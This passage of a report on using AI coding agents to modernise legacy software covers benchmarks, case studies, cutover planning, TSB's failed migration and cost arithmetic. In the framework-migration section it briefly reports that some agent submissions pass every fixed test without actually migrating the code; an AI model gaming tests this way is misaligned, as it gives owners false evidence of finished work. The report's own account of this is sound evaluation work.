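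Unused features have become cheap to translate. The Bun port cost about 31 cents a line, and at that price 12,000 lines of dead code would cost less than $4,000 to translate. Testing unused features costs more, because the recorded data won't cover them and nobody remembers what they should do. An owner who can show from a full year's records that nobody used a feature should remove it before the migration.

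The advice from Fowler's retreat, to copy first and improve later, is sensible for the COBOL billing program. The copy runs on ordinary computers, so agents can test each later improvement against it thousands of times without a mainframe. It can also take over as the oracle once the mainframe is gone. Copying first also gives agents less room to make well-meant changes. In Anthropic's method, reviewers must cite the translation rule behind every fault they report, so any departure becomes a task to fix rather than "a quiet divergence".

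The main danger is that the second stage never happens. The end of support for an old platform often justifies the budget, and that justification is gone once the copy is running. The company could be left with Java that its new programmers dislike as much as the old ones disliked the COBOL. Patel and colleagues also found that when agents built on agents' code, the drop was largest for restructuring. According to LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, teams use AI almost entirely to write new code and hardly ever to refactor legacy systems. That may reflect what teams ask for more than what agents can do, but it means there is little experience to rely on. Copying first also means converting the data twice if the owner wants a new data layout.

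So copying first should be common but not universal. It suits systems whose behaviour the owner wants to keep and whose old platform is expensive or about to disappear. The Fortran simulator runs on ordinary computers, which will stay available, so its owner can restructure it during translation, as Mistral did. Copying the purchasing screens would recreate approval steps that the factory may have abandoned years ago, so their owner should redesign those parts from the start.

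An owner who copies the code first should fund both stages together and define the second by things a script can count, such as the remaining global variables and jumps. Before paying the final bill, the owner can also have someone who did not work on the migration take a real request from the waiting list, make the change in the new code, and record how long it took and what broke.

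## Which industries and kinds of work have hardly used coding agents on old systems?

Owners of legacy software seem to use AI most for explaining old code, which doesn't change the running system. They have published far less about converting stored data or rewriting the programs that control machines. A carmaker and an investment bank have each reported modernising more than 15 million lines of code, but work on MUMPS, the language used in many hospital record systems, has hardly gone beyond experiments.

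General surveys of AI use don't measure how commonly coding agents are used on old systems. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Those figures count a company that uses AI to draft e-mails the same as one that uses it to rewrite its billing program. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before, but that figure doesn't measure legacy work either. Even a count of people using a modernisation tool can mislead. More than 170,000 IBM employees use Bob, the company's coding agent, up from 6,000 at its previous annual conference, but two-thirds of them are not developers, according to IT Leaders' *AIエージェントの本番実装を阻む“壁”の越え方は？*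 (2026).

Published projects and tests are better evidence, but companies tend to publish successes and keep the rest private. A lack of published cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### Explaining and documenting old code

An analyst at the research firm Gartner told CIO Dive that many organisations already get value from AI that describes what an old application does and builds test cases for it. An agent needs only the source code for this work, so it can start before anyone arranges mainframe access.

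APIS IT, which runs computer systems for the Croatian government, tried a preview version of Bob on more than 36 mainframe job scripts and a PL/I application from the early 1990s, almost all of it undocumented. IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob* (2026) reports that operators judged the new documentation of the jobs 100 percent accurate, and that Bob documented a 20-year-old system in EGL, another IBM language, about ten times faster than people could. These figures come from the customer, and the vendor's case study doesn't explain how the operators checked the documentation. People who know a system will spot a false statement more easily than a missing one, and omissions were the main weakness in Swimm's test on the Medicare programs.

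Researchers are still working out how to check such documents when nothing exists to compare them with. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) tries to estimate which descriptions of COBOL are reliable enough to use and which an expert should review. *CoSTAR* (2026) addresses the problem that a COBOL section often makes sense only alongside data definitions elsewhere in the program. For instance, a line that tests for the letter S means little without the definition that S stands for a suspended account. Both papers concern COBOL, and the earlier work that *CoSTAR* cites on MUMPS and mainframe assembly covers only comments on individual lines.

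### Writing missing tests

Missing tests are common even in fairly modern code. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 9,916 open-source Java 8 projects that still built correctly for *MigrationBench*, and 4,814 had no unit tests. They set those aside for research on test generation, because a migration benchmark needs tests to judge the result. Li and colleagues also required tests for the programs in RepoMod-Bench. Such benchmarks therefore leave out the systems that most need tests.

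APIS IT used Bob to build a platform in two days for running automated tests against its services and databases, but a platform like this still needs tests to run. The American Express projects are stronger evidence because their methods generated hundreds of tests for COBOL programs.

Long before deciding whether to migrate, an owner can have an agent write tests that take their expected results from the old program. The phone company could then use these tests to check any later change to its billing program, such as a migration or a new payment method.

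### Version upgrades

Upgrades from Java 8 to Java 17 are among the best-measured uses of agents on old code. Liu and colleagues, who work at Amazon, chose 300 of the larger and more difficult projects that had tests. For a "minimal" migration, a project had to build and pass its tests on Java 17, and the agent could not remove or rename any tests. A "maximal" migration also required the latest major version of every library on a list of 240 common ones.

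| Method | Minimal migration | Maximal migration |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRewrite, which applies fixed rules | 16.33% | 2.00% |
| Agent told to reach Java 17 | 71.67% | 15.33% |
| Agent also told to update every library | not tested | 45.67% |
| The same, with a tool for looking up library versions | not tested | 53.33% |
| Script updates the libraries, then the agent repairs the code | not tested | 53.33% |

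All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding one sentence to the prompt tripled the share of maximal migrations, so the low score was largely due to the agent doing only what it was told. The lookup tool helped because a model's training data doesn't include library versions released later. Using a script to update the libraries gave the same result with 11 percent fewer model calls.

The success rate for minimal migration rose from 71.67 to 97.67 percent when Liu and colleagues required only that the code compile for Java 17. An owner without tests would see a rate near the higher figure and could not tell which upgrades had failed.

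These are still the top scores on Amazon Science's *Leaderboard*, but the best entries there date from February 2026 and include none of the current leading models, so today's agents would probably do better. The projects are also harder than average. On a sample of the full collection, the script and agent together completed 72.79 percent of maximal migrations. Outside Java, an architect at APIS IT said Bob upgraded several .NET services in four to five hours instead of a couple of weeks. So a team with good tests can treat a version upgrade as fairly routine work for an agent, which is encouraging for the Java 7 service.

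### Changing the framework

A framework is ready-made code that handles work such as web requests and database access, and it largely determines how the rest of the program is organised. Replacing one is much harder than upgrading the language. *ScarfBench* (Pavuluri, McGinn and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this task with 34 Java applications, each of which experts had written in Spring, Jakarta EE and Quarkus versions. Agents had to move every application from each framework to the other two, for a total of 204 tasks. The tests used each application from the outside, through its web pages and network requests, so nearly the same tests worked for all three versions.

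Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the 29 small applications, passing 15.3 percent of tests, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best on the five larger ones, passing 12.2 percent. Across the five agents tested, only one migration passed every test.

In Claude's best results on the larger applications, 87 percent of the programs compiled but only 40 percent started, and a program that didn't start scored zero on its tests. On the small applications, reorganising the instructions into separate files for different skills raised the share of Claude's programs that compiled from 47 to 93 percent, but the share of tests passed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

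Results also varied with the target framework. Migrations to Quarkus passed 14 percent of tests and those to Spring passed 12 percent. Migrations to Jakarta EE passed only 2 percent, and more than half of them failed to compile.

These scores probably understate what a supervised team could achieve. Each agent had only one attempt. Among the small applications that started but failed tests, Pavuluri and colleagues attributed between a third and three-fifths of the failures to networks or infrastructure, depending on the agent, and an engineer can sometimes fix such problems quickly. The models also date from early 2026, and Vals AI's results show how much translation between programming languages has improved since. Some submissions pass every fixed test without migrating the code, so *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of changes to a whole project's technology, first checks that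 the agent has migrated it.

### Translation between languages

Most of the large translation projects that companies have published are from COBOL. Toyota Motor North America used AWS Transform to move more than 40 million lines of COBOL to Java, according to CIO Dive. It is unclear how much of that Java came from a language model, because AWS Transform can also convert COBOL by fixed rules. Progress on COBOL is likely to continue, since AI developers now test their models on it. Smith (2026) reports in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* that OpenAI's newest models mostly pass the company's own COBOL migration test, but he adds that translation is only half the challenge.

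Other old languages get much less attention. Tchourakov and colleagues designed their benchmark for legacy code, but it has no tasks in PL/I, RPG, MUMPS or Ada, which is common in defence and aviation.

In an informal check for *Translating PL/I Macro Procedures into Java*, Tateishi and Katsuno (2025) found that many models could translate plain PL/I. Models can still fail on PL/I's macro procedures, which have no equivalent in Java. These are small programs that generate PL/I code before the main program compiles. For example, a macro might generate the code that updates a maximum, using whatever variable names the programmer supplies.

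Tateishi and Katsuno asked two small models to translate ten PL/I macro procedures directly into Java, and neither produced a suitable result for any. In the example they show, the Java assembles the text of a program and never updates the maximum. They then built a tool that runs each macro with placeholders instead of real variable names, which produces a template of the code the macro would generate. Both models translated all ten templates correctly. However, the ten macros totalled only 146 lines. A current agent might work out a similar method by itself, but that would need testing on real PL/I.

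### Interfaces that let new software call old systems

Building an interface seems to suit an agent, which writes a small modern program and can leave the old one unchanged. At APIS IT, Bob took hours to convert a ten-year-old service from SOAP, an older format for requests between programs, to the simpler REST style, and the new service compiled without errors. IBM says the new service kept the existing business logic but doesn't report a comparison of the old and new responses.

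Hospitals are another example. *The Feed* (2026) reports that Josh Mandel showed a coding agent could reconstruct the output of the data interface built by Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, from one patient's exported records. The export also contained data that the interface doesn't provide. This was a demonstration, not a working hospital connection, but the same approach could help a system's owner when the supplier charges for access or no longer exists.

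The Fortran simulator needs an interface that lets a modern program pass inputs to the old code and read back the results. Neither case involves this kind of interface. Building one is a small task, and the physicist could check it by comparing a few runs with and without the interface.

### Converting stored data

A new system usually needs the old system's data in a new layout. If a phone company replaces its customer file, it has to convert packed decimals, fixed-width names and one-letter payment codes for every customer. The safest way to use an agent is to have it write a conversion program, which people can test and run again, instead of having a model convert each record. Free-text notes are an exception because a model may have to read every one.

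The team can check the converted data by counting records, comparing totals and converting a sample back to the old layout. Mistakes in the data are harder to undo than mistakes in code. If the program turns an unknown payment code into "cheque" and the company deletes the old file, nobody can recover the original value.

Moving a database can also mean translating programs stored inside it. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested an agent on translating such programs from Oracle to PostgreSQL, a free database. The researchers installed each translated unit in PostgreSQL, ran it and compared its behaviour with Oracle's. A translation that raised an error still counted as correct if Oracle raised exactly the same one.

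They also ran an "agent" that did nothing as a baseline for every result they reported, which can reveal whether a measure gives credit when no work has been done. The same check would be useful in data conversion, because a conversion that silently drops every difficult record may still finish without errors.

### Security repairs

Seven of the 11 federal systems that GAO selected in 2025 had known vulnerabilities, so there is plenty of security work to do. In the Java service, the repair is often an upgrade to a newer version of a library. The 53.33 percent success rate for maximal migrations roughly indicates how often an agent of early 2026 could upgrade every common library at once. Upgrading one vulnerable library should be easier.

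In other old systems, an agent may have to change the code itself. Tchourakov and colleagues found that agents fix bugs in legacy languages more reliably than they migrate programs, but *Debt Behind the AI Boom* found that AI tools added more security problems to open-source projects than they removed. Neither study tested repairs to known vulnerabilities in legacy systems, so they don't show how well agents make these repairs or how many owners rely on agents to make them. Some vulnerabilities are in an operating system that its vendor no longer supports, and editing the application may not help with those.

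### Banking and insurance

Banks and insurers run a lot of COBOL on mainframes, along with PL/I and other old languages. Morgan Stanley, the US investment bank, has published unusually detailed figures about DevGen.AI, a tool it built on OpenAI's models and introduced in January 2025.

| When | Lines of code | Hours saved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five months | 9 million | about 280,000 | Entrepreneur |
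| February 2026 | about 16 million | not given | American Banker's *Morgan Stanley's Tech Chief Used AI to Crack a Major Coding Problem* |
| Later in 2026 | more than 17 million | more than 1 million | CIO Dive |

The code includes Perl, COBOL and Natural, another old business language. The new versions are in languages such as Java and Python. An executive told CIO Dive that coding tasks that used to take a week now take half a day.

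At first, DevGen.AI only described the old code in plain English, and developers used the descriptions to write the new version. Newer models have since automated part of the translation, according to American Banker. For much of the total, "modernised" therefore probably means that AI explained the code and people rewrote it. The earliest figure may include code that nobody had rewritten, since it counts lines that the tool had "worked through".

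The estimated saving was about 31 hours per thousand lines in 2025 and about 59 in the latest figures. The tool may now do more of the work, or the bank may have changed how it estimates hours. The pace apparently slowed, from nine million lines in the first five months to about seven million in the next nine. The bank may have started with its easier code, or changed what it counts. A million hours spread over about 16,000 developers is only some 60 hours each.

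These figures don't show how many old systems Morgan Stanley has switched off. Batch programs and internal tools are good candidates for agents, but as recently as April, Cognition judged it impossible for an agent to migrate a bank's live account system with little human help.

### Government

Government systems combine old programming languages with decades of law. *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025), by MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, called language models "unproven" on the mixture of assembly, COBOL, Visual Basic 6 and MUMPS in complex US government systems. MITRE studied how well models extract the logic from such code and concluded that they showed promise but still needed human oversight. It based this judgement on models that are now old.

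Croatia's experience is encouraging, but nobody at APIS IT reports having done the difficult part, which is replacing the PL/I code. Bob documented that code and the mainframe jobs, but the programs it rewrote were modern .NET services.

North Carolina's vehicle licensing agency chose the IT services company Kyndryl to replace five COBOL systems with one cloud platform under an $84.8 million contract. According to CIO Dive, the price also covers training and data migration, so cheaper code would reduce only part of it. A government that wants to try agents on tax or benefit rules could start with one old calculation whose results staff can work out by hand.

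### Health care

MUMPS, which dates from the 1960s, is both a programming language and a database. VistA, the record system of the US veterans' hospitals, has run on it for decades, and the related RPMS serves the Indian Health Service. Errors in some of this code could harm patients, for example if a new version of the pharmacy program missed a dangerous combination of drugs.

So far the work with agents looks like preparation and small experiments. In *AI getting better at MUMPS and VistA* (2026), developers discussed turning VistA's data dictionaries into an authoritative reference for models. *VistA & RPMS archive + AI-friendly search index* describes a free collection of 6.3 million files that an agent can search, including source code, manuals and meeting transcripts. In *WorldVistA meeting session* (2026), one developer reported using an agent that had studied the public code to build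 a prototype of a modernised RPMS.

Nobody seems to have published results for a MUMPS migration by agents. But TSRI, a company that converts old code by fixed rules, moved 300,000 lines of VistA from MUMPS to Java in five months, according to its *MUMPS to Java*. Researchers could give agents a similar module and compare the results with TSRI's. VistA's code is public, and free versions of MUMPS run on ordinary computers, so the agents could test their work on invented patients.

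Some health care organisations depend on RPG instead. Nelson (2026), in *Why the RPG Skills Gap Is Healthcare’s True Cybersecurity Blind Spot*, argues that the retirement of RPG developers has become a security risk and that organisations need to plan how to pass on these developers' knowledge. She runs a software company, Izzi, so this is a vendor's opinion. An agent could help at little risk by drafting descriptions of the programs for the remaining developers to correct before they leave. IBM sells RPG support for Bob, but published measurements of how well any agent handles RPG are hard to find.

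### Energy and science

Mistral's reservoir simulator is the best-documented energy case, but its code was self-contained and agents could run it. Programs that need a supercomputer are harder for agents, partly because splitting a calculation across more processors can change the last digits of the answer.

Moving research software between machines is difficult even when the code is new. *XStack* (2026) asked agents to move machine-learning projects from the PyTorch framework on graphics chips to the JAX framework on Google's TPU chips. Seven agents from five AI developers had an average pass rate of 31 percent. Agents that ran the original experiment to the end and compared their results with it tended to pass, while those that submitted untested code tended to fail. Spending more also raised the pass rate, by about the same amount each time the cost doubled.

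A laboratory that has enough computing time to run its old simulator many times is in a good position to use an agent. If one run takes a week on a shared supercomputer, the team first needs smaller cases that finish in minutes.

### Manufacturing control

A factory's purchasing and stock programs resemble other business software. Alves and colleagues studied one such system, written in Visual Basic, which has been in use for over two decades and supports more than 200 clients. The agent's version left out the approval step for purchases.

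The computers that run the machines, called controllers, are quite different. Engineers often program them in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a wiring diagram. Each "rung" contains conditions and an action, such as starting a conveyor if the guard is closed and nobody has pressed the stop button. The controller runs the rungs in order many times a second, so changing their order can change what the machine does.

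Controller manufacturers use incompatible file formats, which makes it hard to change supplier. *Ladder Logic Translation using Large Language Models in Industrial Automation* (Ogundare, Ekpo and Wiggins, 2026) describes a system that translated a program from Rockwell's format to Siemens's. The system combined a model given extra training on matched examples with fixed rules that prepared the input and corrected common mistakes. It translated 396 of the program's 437 elements (90.6 percent) correctly. It did worst on branches, where a rung offers more than one path to an action, with 35 of 41 correct.

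Six of the 64 rungs were wrong or incomplete, and a single bad rung can start a machine at the wrong time. The test covered one program, and Ogundare and colleagues counted correct elements but did not report a trial on a physical controller. Much remains untested, including whether a general agent with a simulator could find and repair those six rungs itself.

### Telecoms and airlines

Phone companies have old billing programs and also depend on old software in network equipment. Cisco, which makes such equipment, plans to replace nearly all of its legacy code within two years and has given one engineer (two in the headline) an unlimited AI budget to do it, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). Cisco has yet to meet this ambitious target, and its code may have little in common with a phone company's billing programs. Ahmed and Galib's telecom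 examples are closer to billing, but they are short synthetic programs.

Many airline reservation systems descend from ones written in the 1960s, partly in assembly language, for a specialised IBM operating system. They answer live requests from thousands of travel agents and websites at the same time, and must never sell the last seat to two people. Modernising them therefore involves both a rare platform and the kind of work that is hardest for agents. An airline could still use an agent on the programs around the reservation system, such as those that produce nightly reports, without changing the code that sells seats.

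### Four reasons for a gap

It would be a mistake to treat every gap in this evidence as an opportunity that owners have missed.

| Reason for the gap | Examples | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone seems to have tried | Migrating MUMPS with agents, documenting RPG | A small trial |
| Agents fail too often | Moving Java applications to Jakarta EE, translating PL/I macros directly | Better models or more preparation |
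| Running the code is unsafe or forbidden | Controllers on a working production line, hospital systems with real patients | A simulator or a separate test copy |
| The old system is cheap enough to keep | A Fortran simulator that still gives good results | Often nothing needs to |

Only work on which coding agents are untried is clearly an unused opportunity. Documenting RPG code and writing tests for old business programs look especially promising, because a failed attempt wastes little time or money and leaves the old system unchanged. Using agents on MUMPS code is riskier, though publicly available code makes a first trial easy to run.

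Tasks that agents fail at today are worth retesting every few months. The framework results came from models that are already out of date, so an owner who dismissed agents on that evidence could miss a large improvement. Better models help less when nobody can safely run the code. Without a simulator, even an excellent agent can't find out whether its new ladder logic stops the conveyor in time, and testing it on the factory floor could injure workers.

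Some owners are right to leave their systems alone. A Gartner analyst told CIO Dive that modernisation is more an unsolved business problem than a technical one, because owners struggle to show that the benefits justify the cost and retraining. Gartner also predicts that more than 70 percent of mainframe migrations begun in 2026 will fail because technology leaders overestimate what generative AI can do. Although this is only a forecast, it gives owners a reason to ask what a migration would achieve.

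Agents can also strengthen the case for keeping an old system. An executive at Ensono, an IT services company, argues that AI makes it easier to stay on the mainframe. If an agent can explain the COBOL, write tests for it and help with small changes, the shortage of COBOL programmers becomes less urgent. The phone company might then get most of what it wanted from a migration without moving its billing program.

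## What holds up a migration once the code is written?

Suppose agents have rewritten the phone company's billing program in Java, and it matches the COBOL in every test. Before the company can send bills with the new program, it has to move its customers' data, reconnect the programs that use the bills, train staff and switch over. Several people also have to accept the risk of switching. Agents can prepare much of this work, but they can't make month-end come sooner or answer to a regulator if something goes wrong.

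### Who decides at each step

The table shows a typical division of responsibilities, though this differs between organisations. The change board is a committee that decides whether a new version may go into live use.

| Step | Who usually decides | What agents can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the data | The department that owns the records | Writing and testing the conversion program | Settling doubtful records |
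| Connect other programs | The owner of each receiving program | Listing the connections and adapting the files | Waiting for other organisations to test their side |
| Test speed and security | The heads of operations and security | Writing load tests and looking for flaws | Setting up equipment that matches the live system |
| Parallel run | The department that uses the results | Sorting and explaining mismatches | Waiting for month-ends and other real events |
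| Approval | The change board, and for large changes the directors | Assembling the evidence | Reading it and accepting the risk |
| Training | The managers of the staff who will use the system | Drafting guides and exercises | Taking staff away from their normal work |
| Cutover | A named executive | Writing rehearsal scripts and watching for errors | Finding a quiet period |
| Switching off the old system | Its owner, with finance and legal staff | Finding programs that still use it | Keeping records for as long as the law requires |

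Steps that involve other organisations are the hardest to speed up. The billing program might send files to a printing firm and to the banks that collect direct debits. An agent could adapt the bank file in an afternoon, but if the bank tests files from new systems only once a month, a single field in the wrong position delays the migration by a month.

Regulators can ask for evidence before a migration and impose penalties afterwards, though they often have no formal vote on it. That makes directors careful, which is one reason approval takes longer at a bank than at a factory.

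Most of the savings depend on switching off the old system. If one forgotten tax report still needs the mainframe every quarter, the company keeps paying for both systems. An agent can search the mainframe's logs for programs that still read the old files, but the logs have to cover a full year to reveal an annual job.

### Moving the data over a weekend

Suppose the phone company has 2 billion call records to move, and its conversion program handles 20,000 a second. Copying them takes about 28 hours. If billing stops at 8 p.m. on Friday and must restart by 6 a.m. on Monday, the team has 58 hours. With 12 hours of checks, it finishes at noon on Sunday. Restoring the old system would take another 10 hours, so somebody has to decide by 8 p.m. on Sunday whether to go ahead, which leaves eight hours for anything unexpected.

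The team can gain time by copying older records weeks in advance and moving only recent changes over the weekend. It should also rehearse the whole move, partly to find records that the new system rejects, such as one for a customer with no payment code. An agent can list these records and suggest corrections, but the billing department has to decide how to treat them.

Returning to the old system becomes much harder once the new one takes its first payment, because the old system has no record of that payment. To keep that option, the team needs a program that converts new data back into the old format. Writing this program takes little work with agents, which matters because the company hopes never to use it.

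### How much time faster coding saves

If coding takes up a share s of a project and becomes k times faster, then

New time ÷ old time = (1 − s) + s ÷ k

If coding takes 30 percent of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the whole project takes 73 percent of its former time (70 percent for the other work plus 3 percent for coding). A two-year migration would finish about six months early.

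| Coding's share of the project | Time if coding is ten times faster | Time if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 30% | 73% | 70% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 70% | 37% | 30% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |

The share matters far more than any further increase in speed, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it from completed legacy migrations. *SIX MYTHS CIOS MUST AVOID IN AI-BASED IT MODERNIZATION* (2026), by the consultancy BCG and CAST, which sells code analysis tools, gives the most believable estimate of the overall gain, a productivity increase of more than 40 percent when an organisation manages the work properly. At 40 percent, the same work takes 1 ÷ 1.4, or 71 percent, of its former time, close to the result for a 30 percent share. Both companies have an interest in optimistic figures. BCG's description of the steps in a modernisation ends with testing, so the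 estimate may leave out approval and cutover.

BCG and CAST also write that AI can bring a product to market up to five times sooner. A fivefold gain would require agents to make 89 percent of the project ten times faster, leaving 11 percent for work they can't speed up. Anthropic promises COBOL modernisation in "quarters instead of years". Cutting three years to three quarters would require the same tenfold speed-up on 83 percent of the project. Anthropic says that exploring and analysing the old code takes most of the effort, but it gives no figure.

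Agents speed up more than coding. Suppose coding takes 30 percent of a project and becomes ten times faster, while analysis and test-writing take another 30 percent and become three times faster. The project then takes 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.40, or 53 percent, of its former time, which an owner could reasonably hope for. But the work that agents didn't speed up, originally 40 percent of the project, would now take three-quarters of the time, and a better model would hardly shorten that work.

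These calculations assume that the steps follow one another. If the company trains its staff while agents write the code, and training takes longer than coding, faster coding saves no time. At the other extreme, Bun had no customer accounts to convert, and its creator could approve the new version himself. Anthropic shipped the Rust version inside Claude Code in June.

### Target, certificate and promotion policy

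Anthropic is more cautious in *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* (2026). It says that agents can finish modernisations in months, but that change management (getting people to approve and adopt a change) still determines how quickly they proceed. The document's six steps define a target, a certificate and a promotion policy.

The target is the system the owner wants to end up with. For the phone company, that might be a Java service on its existing servers that produces the same bills to the penny and finishes each night's work by 5 a.m. A certificate is evidence that a particular piece of new code meets the target. It could record that version 12 of the pricing module gave the same results as the COBOL on a million stored calls, and list the planted faults that the tests caught.

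A promotion policy sets out who may move software from testing towards live use, and on what evidence. The company could let a module that formats letters go live with a certificate and one reviewer's approval, but require the finance director's approval for any module that changes a charge.

Agreeing on these rules early can save more time than using a faster agent. Suppose the new system has 200 modules and the change board can examine five a week. Approval takes 40 weeks, even if agents wrote all the code in two weeks. If the rules send only the 30 riskiest modules to the board, approval takes six weeks. The board has to accept the risk of never examining the other 170, and no agent can make that decision for it.

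### TSB's failed cutover

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on computer systems that belonged to Lloyds, its former parent. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, the two banks began moving TSB to a new version of Sabadell's platform. The Lloyds systems were stable, and TSB could have used them until 2024, according to the *FINAL NOTICE* (2022) in which the Prudential Regulation Authority, the banking regulator, explains its penalty against TSB.

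TSB chose a date first and fitted the work to it. It aimed for November 2017, a date it later admitted was "based on very little information". When the work fell behind, TSB publicly promised to move in the first quarter of 2018, almost a month before its board approved a new plan. It moved most of its operations in a single weekend in April 2018, with almost no way to reverse the move.

| April 2018 | What happened |
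|---|---|
| 5th | Sabadell's IT company, SABIS, wrote that it was confident in the platform, with some tests unfinished |
| 10th | TSB's board approved formal notice to Lloyds, which committed the bank to moving |
| 17th | The final report on speed and reliability tests arrived in the afternoon |
| 18th | The board considered a 972-page memo on whether the bank was ready |
| 19th | A committee of the board authorised executives to start |
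| 20th–22nd | Executives moved the data, and the committee approved completion |

A week before it received the final test report, TSB committed itself to leaving its old IT platform. The memo would take 32 hours to read at two minutes a page.

The new platform ran in two data centres that shared the live work, so one could carry on if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the last few weeks it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB made this decision informally, kept no record of it and did not refer it to senior managers, because its IT staff did not see a risk.

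TSB's data arrived safely, but customers then lost their connections to the mobile app and online banking, partly because of configuration errors across the two data centres. Telephone banking failed too, all 550 branches had problems, and worried customers added to the traffic. According to the Bank of England, TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid £32.7 million in redress and £48.65 million in fines.

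The Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 (*FINAL NOTICE*, 2023). The Bank of England said he had not considered carefully enough whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready.

TSB had collected documents that resembled certificates, but the regulator found that SABIS's letter, and the statements from other suppliers behind it, consisted partly of expectations rather than reports of finished work. A useful certificate has to include the test, the equipment it ran on, and the result.

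This migration did not use a coding agent. One might have helped, because the programme ran late from the start and faster coding would have left more time for tests. But directors who know that agents are fast may choose an earlier date, which would put the tests under the same pressure.

### Moving customers in stages

Teijiz (2026) argues in *How to Migrate a Legacy Monolith Incrementally Without a Big-Bang Rewrite* that migrations usually start to fail when people plan them as a single event. The new system can replace the old one gradually. Anthropic also recommends replacing one component at a time, so the team can correct a failure while it is small.

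The phone company could bill 1,000 customers from the new system for a month, then 50,000, then everyone. If the first bills are wrong, staff can correct them by hand. But the company has to run both systems for months and enter every price change twice. A family discount might also depend on one customer in the old system and another in the new one.

Migrating in stages helps only if the team acts on the problems each stage reveals. TSB had moved some functions to the new platform early, and several suffered outages or recovered slowly. It reassured itself that the platform would have matured by the main move. It also never adequately rehearsed with SABIS recovering from a failure as large as the one that followed.

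### IBM's shares and IBM's reply

Anthropic published its article on COBOL on 23 February 2026. IBM's shares fell 13.2 percent that day, their biggest daily fall since October 2000 (Daily Sabah, *IBM shares slump most since 2000 amid Anthropic AI tool shock*, 2026), and closed at $223.35 (Gairola, *IBM Stock Is Trending After Crating 13%*, 2026).

IBM's head of software replied the same day in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), arguing that a mainframe's value comes from the platform, which gives Java programs the same speed, security and reliability as COBOL programs. An owner who leaves the platform has to redesign the data, replace the software the program runs on and make sure that transactions still complete correctly.

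IBM's sales provide a rough test of whether customers are leaving. For the first quarter, IBM (2026) reported double-digit growth in infrastructure revenue, which includes mainframes. Its shares more than recovered from their February fall, and by 7 July they stood above $306, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Then IBM announced a poor second quarter, and they fell 25 percent, to $217 (Fortune, 2026). That fall was nearly twice as large as February's.

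IBM reported that its mainframe revenue was 42 percent lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and that revenue from transaction-processing software, most of which runs on mainframes, was 8 percent lower. IBM had launched a new mainframe a year before, which made the fall look worse. In *Arvind Krishna's Letter to IBM Investors*, IBM's chief executive, Krishna (2026), blamed customers' rush to buy scarce servers and memory, their worries about cybersecurity, and IBM's own failure to close large deals. He added that customers with 85 percent of installed mainframe capacity were keeping or increasing it. In the third quarter, IBM reported that mainframe revenue was still down 20 percent on the year before, but revenue from transaction-processing software was up 9 percent.

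These figures don't look like a mass departure. Futurum Group's *IBM Q2 FY 2026* also concludes that the risk to IBM is the uneven timing of purchases, not rapid displacement. But the 85 percent measures capacity, so many small customers could leave without changing it much. Eight months is also too short a test, because a bank that decided in February to abandon its mainframe would still have been using it in October, and might have bought extra capacity to run the old and new systems in parallel.

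TSB's experience supports Thomas's argument, since its problems came mostly from configuration, capacity and supplier management, although coding errors contributed. Anthropic has the stronger case where the COBOL does not run on a mainframe. Thomas himself estimates that such code makes up roughly 40 percent of all COBOL, and VentureBeat identifies it as the part of the market where Claude Code can compete.

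Thomas's argument also weakens the case for keeping COBOL. If the platform provides the same guarantees whatever the language, a company could translate the billing program into Java and leave it on the mainframe. That would ease the shortage of programmers without most of the work Thomas describes, though the company would still pay for the mainframe.

### The cost of leaving a system alone

An owner who does nothing avoids the risk of a failed cutover but keeps paying for the old system. The personnel agency, for example, expected its costs to rise by 10 to 15 percent a year. Upkeep can also leave an IT department with little capacity for new work, according to BCG.

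Suppose a migration would cost $10 million without agents. If coding accounts for 30 percent of that and agents cut its cost by 90 percent, the total falls to $7.3 million. The old system costs $2 million a year to run, and the new one would cost $0.8 million. The table shows how long the savings would take to cover the migration's cost, counted from the day the company switches off the old system.

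| | Old running costs stay level | Old running costs rise 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 8.3 years | 5.7 years |
| With agents | 6.1 years | 4.6 years |

In this example, rising running costs strengthen the case for migration slightly more than agents do. Model fees are minor, at about $50 to rewrite 12 Visual Basic features. Risk can matter more, because a 5% chance of a $20 million failure adds $1 million to the expected cost, over a third of what agents saved.

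It makes sense for owners to wait for better agents if today's agents can't yet write the code correctly. If they can, waiting saves little time, because coding already takes only 3 of the remaining 73 parts of the timetable. Meanwhile, the people who could settle doubtful records and approve the business rules may retire.

### Changing critical systems quickly

Agents also increase the number of changes that are ready to go live, and any of them could cause an outage. Suppose one change in 200 does. An organisation that makes 20 changes a month has about a 10 percent chance of at least one outage that month. If it makes 100, the chance is

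1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

In November 2026 Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency all had technical failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. It adds that AI tools are finding new security flaws, and that the race to patch them can itself cause glitches. But nobody has established a common cause, and the US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked. The outages show how many people an error in a critical system can affect, but they are not evidence that AI-written code is failing.

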